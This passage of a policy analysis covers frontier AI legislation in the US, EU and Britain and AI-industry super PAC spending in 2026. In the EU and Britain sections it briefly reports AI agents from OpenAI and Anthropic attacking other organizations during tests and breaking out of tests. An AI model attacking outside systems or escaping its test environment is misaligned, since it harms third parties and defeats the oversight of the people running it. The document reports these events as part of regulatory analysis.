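In return, Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, decide how their own agencies use it, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's law on disclosing training data, which the June draft would have overridden, would probably survive.

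The bill's sponsors narrowed the preemption but made it permanent by dropping the June draft's three-year limit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia complained in December about a three-year provision, which the introduced bill does not contain.

Section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. States could not make the developer of a smaller but dangerous model publish a safety plan, and federal law would not require one either. Newsom raised concerns about such models when he vetoed SB 1047. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap could widen as training methods improve.

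Timing is another weakness. The preemption would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to publish their federal safety plans and arrange their first audits. During that year, there might be no state or federal law requiring a plan. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps the state laws in force until the federal requirements begin.

On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

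LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the original bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that Trahan had not released the full text, and at the start of December she was still rewriting the bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

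### One rulebook or many

The industry's main argument is that a company selling the same product nationwide shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that differing state laws could disrupt innovation when it matters most for competing with other countries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Small companies would struggle most because they can't afford a lawyer for each state.

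In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on how much state laws slow AI adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and Broadband Breakfast points out that both assumptions are CCIA's own. A different assumption about adoption could remove most of the savings.

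The estimate is also about state AI laws in general. Safety rules for a few frontier companies can't have much effect on how quickly hospitals and shops adopt AI, so using the $600 billion figure to support the FRONTIER Act's narrow preemption would be misleading. The same goes for CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, and very few were about frontier safety.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of the problem at a panel on December 1. Some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that companies could use to do it, which makes it hard for companies to obey the law. But this difficulty comes from online safety rules, and the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their rules protecting minors from AI. The patchwork argument is weakest for the frontier safety laws that the Act would override, because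 those laws already share most of their definitions.

A stronger argument for federal rules on frontier AI is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. A model that California failed to check could harm people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. An order to stop a dangerous model is also much more useful if it applies nationwide. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said at the same panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

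But this is an argument for having a federal law, not for abolishing stricter state ones. The states reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act supports his point, since so much of it comes from laws the states had already tried. A state can also respond faster when a new danger appears. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said, and permanent preemption would be even harder to defend on those grounds.

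EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would use the ordinary rules of preemption to settle any direct conflict between state and federal requirements. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have little reason to add to it, and companies would get something close to a single standard without a ban on state laws.

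Trahan's floor comes close to this, but it gives the companies much less than the original bill did, because they would have to obey any stricter state law as well as the federal one. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is stricter if one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other has tougher audits. A floor therefore gives the industry less reason to support the bill, which still needs support from at least four Republican senators and a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard.

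Restoring the original preemption would lose Democratic support. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the California congressman House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

### Blocking a law and passing one

Opponents of preemption only needed to keep Congress from acting, which is easier than getting it to pass a law. The same veto points that protected the state laws now make it harder to pass the FRONTIER Act. The defeat of the moratorium is therefore poor evidence that Congress can pass a safety law that the companies oppose.

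It is also hard to say how much voters contributed to the moratorium's defeat. The governors and attorneys general who fought it had their own powers to defend and could call their senators directly. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, no answer won even a third of them, so senators could not have been following a clear public demand for state control. The 99–1 vote is better evidence that state officials from both parties can stop the industry when they work together than that voters can. Voters may have helped indirectly, because few politicians wanted to explain why they had let technology companies escape laws protecting children.

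Defeating the moratorium preserved the state laws, though it did not make any company change its models. It also seems to have led supporters of preemption to offer more in exchange. In 2025 the industry's allies offered the states nothing. A year later Obernolte, a Republican who favors a national standard, backed audits, daily fines and a power to shut models down.

Other events pushed in the same direction. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Hugging Face attack then came to light two days before the FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether the companies will accept the tougher terms. The nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July did not include CCIA.

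## The European Union and Britain

AI was not a leading issue in the European Parliament elections of June 2024 or in the British general election a month later. Yet by the end of 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, could fine a frontier company 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Britain had a well-regarded government institute for testing AI models, but no law required companies to let it test their models.

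### How frontier models got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its amendments. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version that covered what it called foundation models. Developers of these models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks before release, register the models in an EU database and summarize the copyrighted material used in training.

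OpenAI had started lobbying before it released ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. Parliament's version left out earlier wording that might have treated them as high-risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for AI regulation around the world at the time. In May 2023 he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

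The national governments came closer to removing the rules. An EU law also needs the approval of the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, under which companies would write codes of conduct and face no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young company to protect. Mistral, a Paris startup, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha made a similar case in Germany.

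Blocking a law in the Council normally takes at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47%, so they needed only one more country to block the rules. The other negotiators therefore had to offer them something.

The December 2023 deal kept binding rules but applied the demanding ones only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold California later chose. Probably only GPT-4 and one or two other models were that large at the time, so Mistral avoided the demanding rules. Models have since grown a great deal, and the threshold now covers many developers it originally exempted.

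### The rules and the code of practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, tell the businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattack. These extra duties also apply to openly released models.

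These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

A code of practice fills in the Act's details. Independent experts wrote it over about ten months, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. A company can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, or refuse to sign and show it some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must bring in outside evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They must also report incidents by set deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

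OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, avoiding the commitments on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the code required more than Meta was already doing. The signatures are weaker evidence that the code required anything new, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety plans of the kind it requires.

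### The omnibus

In the summer of 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. That November, the Commission proposed a partial delay in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the package became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

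The omnibus did not change the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models. It most benefited employers, banks and manufacturers that use AI in risky settings. That May, Colorado had loosened its rules for the same kinds of business.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and restrict or recall it. The Act therefore reaches level 4, but only within Europe. The Commission can't stop a company from training or selling a model in the United States. The maximum fine for breaking the model rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

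The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first requests for information that August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or joined informal talks with the office. Some news reports wrongly suggest that the office questioned all of these companies about safety.

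A year after the duty to publish summaries began, more than 30 companies had not published any. Some may have had only older models, which had a later deadline. The others seem to have waited for someone to enforce the law.

Mondaq calls the AI Office's requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act's article on models lets the Commission require documents, so companies would still be taking a risk if they ignored the requests.

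In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their agents attacked other organizations during tests. Several news outlets called this an investigation, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

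The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers dispute whether it applies here (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official said the Act doesn't cover testing but does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

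The official's reading is sensible as policy, because the exemption assumes that tests stay inside the laboratory, but its legal basis is weaker. The Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the market, and hacking another company probably doesn't count as doing that. The Commission would have an easier case if any of the models involved were already on sale in Europe. Timing would still complicate that case, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties were in force but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

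Virkkunen said that the companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing, but that a company calling its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. By early December 2026 the Commission had not restricted any model.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and no bill followed.

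The government's reasons for delaying the bill kept changing. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which pushed it back to a later session of Parliament. In December ministers said existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026.

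The explanation for the delay changed several times in two years. A more likely reason for the whole delay is that Britain feared losing American investment and early access to American models. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports that critics blamed industry lobbying and pressure from the United States.

The British public did not ask for the delay, and polls show support for regulating AI. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI and so had an interest in the results. 87% favored making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% favored banning AI that is smarter than humans. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, asked a more modest question and found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed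 it, up from 62% two years earlier.

Neither poll measured salience, which seems to have been low. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who supports ControlAI, complained about "how far down I had to scroll" to find news of the Hugging Face attack (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

### ControlAI and the parliamentarians

ControlAI lobbied legislators directly, asking them to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the government should deliver on its promise of binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how about three staff with no parliamentary contacts began approaching politicians in December 2024. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 signatures.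 Of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters, nearly half signed, though those who agree to meet may be easier to persuade than those who don't.

The post's two writers recommend giving ControlAI more money, and they disclose a conflict of interest: they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Their figures allow a less favorable assessment than theirs. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 were split almost equally between the two houses at Westminster, so about 46 of the 650 members of the Commons, or 7%, had signed.

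Voters played a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists. According to the post, these emails led to roughly five to ten signatures.

ControlAI was persuading backbenchers, who had no control over whether a bill appeared, while the industry was talking to ministers. Government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 record at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet AI companies, and the records don't show what anyone said.

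In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or sidestepping the authorities. A regulator could hardly test for that ability before the system existed, which is presumably why the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors".

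More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Without the government's support, the bill had almost no chance of passing. Government business takes priority in the Commons on nearly every sitting day, and bills from individual members compete for 13 Fridays a session, when opponents can talk until time runs out.

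Two parliamentary committees, which can recommend laws but not pass them, then called for AI legislation. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous release. The business committee wanted a bill in the next session and a new regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Those powers would be level 4 and would go further than the EU's by reaching models still in development.

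### A cyber bill and a speech

Legislators who wanted binding AI rules in 2026 had to attach them to other legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and health, was already moving through Parliament. In March, Sobel and about ten other MPs tabled an amendment that would have let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea. Peers also proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*).

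In October, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

A week later the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought it addressed very little of the problem. On his reading, the amendment lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and leaves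 near-miss reporting voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

Both could prove right, because the clause depends on regulations the government has yet to write. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says these will follow consultation with industry. If the regulations require AI developers to report incidents, Britain will reach level 2. The bill had not become law by the start of December.

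On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He called for an international agreement under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Britain will pursue this agreement in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies. In the meantime, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help, both of which are level 1 measures.

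Voters don't seem to have prompted the speech. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects press accounts that attribute it to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to bring an AI minister into the cabinet (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). He also said people in the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, reminded him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about it (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

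The case for Britain's voluntary approach is that it lets the AI Security Institute test models before release, and that companies might be less open with a regulator. But the Trump administration blocked foreign testers from American models for a time in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that testing had resumed by October. A British law could not have forced Washington to allow testing, but it could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

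### Why the outcomes differ

In both the EU and Britain, legislators could add AI rules only to a bill that the executive had already started. The Commission alone can propose most EU laws, and it happened to have an AI bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared. Members of the European Parliament could add rules for frontier models to it, and no committee chair or president could then block it alone. British legislators had no similar bill to amend. When the government introduced a cybersecurity bill, they proposed many AI amendments to it, and ministers used their majority to decide which ones passed.

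So the EU bound frontier companies even though people weren't voting on AI. Public attention still mattered. The Commission's officials had left general-purpose models out of their proposal, and these were added only because ChatGPT suddenly became famous. Officials who can propose laws can also propose loosening them, as the omnibus showed, and few voters will notice.

It is also unclear how much the Act has changed what companies do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier law, so if it gets most of the same delays, the AI Act can't be the main cause of Europe's. Privacy law, which is similar in both places, is a more likely cause.

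The British case is weaker evidence than it first appears that sympathetic legislators can achieve nothing against a government that controls the parliamentary timetable. ControlAI's supporters came from several parties but made up only 7% of MPs. Labour's manifesto is a better example, because more than 400 Labour MPs won their seats on a promise to regulate these companies, and two years later their own government had not introduced a bill.

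Britain's government could have done at least as much as New York and Illinois if it had wanted to, since both states are much smaller than Britain and passed binding laws. Size may also help explain why Britain has done less than the European Union. No frontier company wants to lose a market of 450 million people, while Britain has about 69 million and depends on American technology.

British campaigners have pushed a reluctant government to legislate before. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005. By lgonza's account, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in support. Eighteen months after the launch, the government put a climate bill in its program, and the bill became law in 2008. Signing a motion is easier than endorsing ControlAI's statement, and the public already knew about climate change.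 But the MPs who signed the motion had heard from their own voters, which very few of ControlAI's signatories had.

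## The AI industry's super PACs in the 2026 elections

AI companies in Britain lobby ministers in meetings. In the United States, their executives and investors can also spend unlimited sums on elections through super PACs. In the 2026 campaign they built two large rival networks: Leading the Future, which wanted one light set of national rules in place of state laws, and Public First, which wanted stricter rules and a continuing role for the states. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

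### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its main super PAC collects donations and passes money to two others: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run ads about AI policy without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026).

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) lists other donors, including the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Most of these donors make money from AI and could expect to make more if states couldn't regulate it.

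The group doesn't oppose every state AI law. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it supported New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had by then rewritten to resemble California's SB 53. But it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, largely because he had pushed for the stricter original version.

Leading the Future had less money than it advertised. It announced $140 million in commitments, spent at least $54 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, by Stan's account. A Public First memo puts the remainder at $30 million, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Either figure leaves more than $50 million unexplained. Part of the gap is probably a second $25 million that the Brockmans promised and never gave. Some of the missing money may have paid for staff or for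 Build American AI's ads.

### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC can back either.

The network wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, companies building advanced AI to tell the authorities what they are doing, and whistleblowers to have legal protection. But Carson told CNBC that federal preemption of state laws would be a natural part of the constitutional order if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach.

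Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action early in 2026. Scripps News later reported that the company had given half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised, which would be about $40 million. Anthropic gains if the law requires its rivals to take precautions it already takes.

Anthropic said Public First Action could use the company's $20 million only to educate the public about AI policy, not on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The super PAC has to name the nonprofit as the source, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name its own donors. Anthropic's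 chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to a super PAC, Public First PAC, so voters can see his donation.

Relying so heavily on undisclosed donors is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more open. Leading the Future has a transparency problem too. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

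### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight AI regulation in the states (Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By August 2026, more than $20 million of AI industry money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state-level races, according to the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)). A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas alone.

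State races get much less attention than congressional ones, but every binding American safety law for frontier AI companies so far is a state law. A company that wants to avoid another law like SB 53 might do better to spend on a few state senate races than on electing a new member of Congress.

Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers started in June 2026 with money from tech workers, campaigns for strict safety rules and workers' rights. It had under $400,000 at the end of that month but later spent more than $2 million. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that another group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation.

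| Group | Aim | Known funders | Where it mostly spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A national framework in place of state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Congressional primaries and safe seats |
| Public First | Stricter rules, with states free to make their own | Anthropic, Amodei, employees of AI companies | Congressional primaries |
| Meta's committees | Fewer state AI rules | Meta | State races |
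| Guardrails Alliance | Strict safety rules and workers' rights | Tech workers, including some at OpenAI | Congressional races |

### The crypto model

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the strategy is to build a huge fund, attack candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and support allies and possible allies in both parties.

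The attacks are meant to frighten other politicians, so a group needs to make only a few. Supporting likely winners gives the group allies in office and an impressive record of wins. The ads rarely mention the industry because few voters would choose a senator based on cryptocurrency rules.

Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake spent about $40 million against him, and he lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump carried by 11. Trump's margin alone could explain the defeat, but other senators couldn't be sure of that, and their uncertainty helped the crypto industry. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

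In 2026 Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat from Jon Husted, the sponsor of the data center bill that failed in September. Brown campaigned on voters' unease about data centers, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, saw early why crypto's super PAC model might not suit AI. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, and most of the rest had no reason to think about it, a situation Culpepper would call quiet politics. Far more people fear losing their jobs to AI or live near a proposed data center, so an opponent can tell voters who is paying for the ads and expect them to care.

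The AI networks therefore kept AI out of most of their ads. The Texas Tribune describes an American Mission ad that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad supported investment in technology to defeat China but never mentioned AI. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf, and he won his primary. His victory doesn't show that Republicans in his district wanted light AI regulation, because the ad didn't cover the subject.

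### The record

In the best count after the election, by Bloomberg and published by NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress had won and two races were undecided. The network's candidate in one of the undecided races, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, lost (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026). Therefore, 41 or 42 of the 48 candidates won, or roughly 85% to 88%.

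Public First won 10 of its 17 congressional races after spending more than $63 million by its own count. The winning candidates it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado AI Act, which his state had repealed that May. The network gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

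Bloomberg's two totals add up to at least $117 million, far more than the $79 million that Stan cites for all AI super PACs. Bloomberg's and Stan's figures probably measure different things. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that federal filings list independent expenditures separately from transfers between committees. A count of independent expenditures leaves out staff, nonprofit ads and gifts to other committees, but adding up everything each committee paid out would double-count money passed from one committee to another.

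### Why the win rates mislead

Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so any group can get a high win rate by backing the favorites. Leading the Future's win rate is much higher than Public First's, but a fairer test starts with the race ratings that political analysts published before the network spent anything. Converting each rating to a probability of winning and adding the probabilities gives the number of wins to expect without the network's help.

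In this example, the two networks back as many candidates as the real ones do, but the probabilities and the mix of races are invented.

| Rating before the spending | Chance of winning | Network A's candidates | Expected wins | Network B's candidates | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98% | 38 | 37.2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Leaning the candidate's way | 80% | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Toss-up | 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
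| Leaning the opponent's way | 20% | 0 | 0.0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 48 | 44.0 | 17 | 9.3 |

If Network A wins 41 seats, it can claim an 85% success rate, even though that is 3 fewer seats than expected. If Network B wins 10 seats, its success rate is only 59%, but 10 wins is slightly more than expected.

The date of the ratings matters. On September 16 Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including Mississippi and South Carolina, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The Cook Political Report, which rates election races, then considered Mississippi solidly Republican, but changed its rating to "leaning Republican" in October. Using the October rating in the example would cut Hyde-Smith's chance of winning from 98% to 80%, and her defeat would look less like a failure.

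Results in different races also tend to miss expectations in the same direction. Democrats gained seats across the country in 2026, so a network that backed many Republicans would have fallen short of expectations even if its ads worked. A network that beats expectations may have used private polls to pick candidates who were stronger than their ratings. The test can therefore show that a network's boast is empty, but not that its money changed a result.

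Primaries have no such ratings, so an analyst would need early polls instead. White's *Election results*, which combines AI and crypto super PACs, found that their primary money achieved its goal in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but that only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side. The seat count made the groups look more successful because it gave a cheap, easy race the same weight as an expensive defeat.

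### Can political ads change votes?

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) analyzed 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and researchers compared their votes with those of voters left alone. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

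The main reason seems to be party loyalty. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where party loyalty doesn't apply.

Most of their experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, while super PACs spend heavily on television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, which saw different numbers of ads. They found that television ads do win votes, and have a much larger effect in races for Congress and state office than for president. The ads worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting more of a candidate's existing supporters to vote.

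The two studies can both be right, because an average effect close to zero in experiments with mail and canvassers doesn't rule out a small effect from television. A small effect can decide a close race but can't save a candidate who is well behind, and it shrinks when the other side advertises just as much.

On this evidence, the AI networks were right to concentrate on primaries. Gober's race was a promising place to spend because many voters wouldn't have known the candidates and one group paid for much of his advertising. State races may offer even better value, which is a reason to take Meta's spending there seriously.

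Kalla and Broockman found another exception that could hurt the industry. Campaigns persuaded voters in general elections when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Support for a local data center is very unpopular, so telling persuadable voters that an opponent supports one might be more effective than most political advertising. No experiment on the 2026 races has tested this.

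### The retreat from general elections

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, by Sledge's count. They spent very little after that, and just before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to its contested races.

By October 26, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, HR NEWS reports. Only 31% of Leading the Future's spending, or about $2.3 million, had gone to competitive races. The network still had $34 million.

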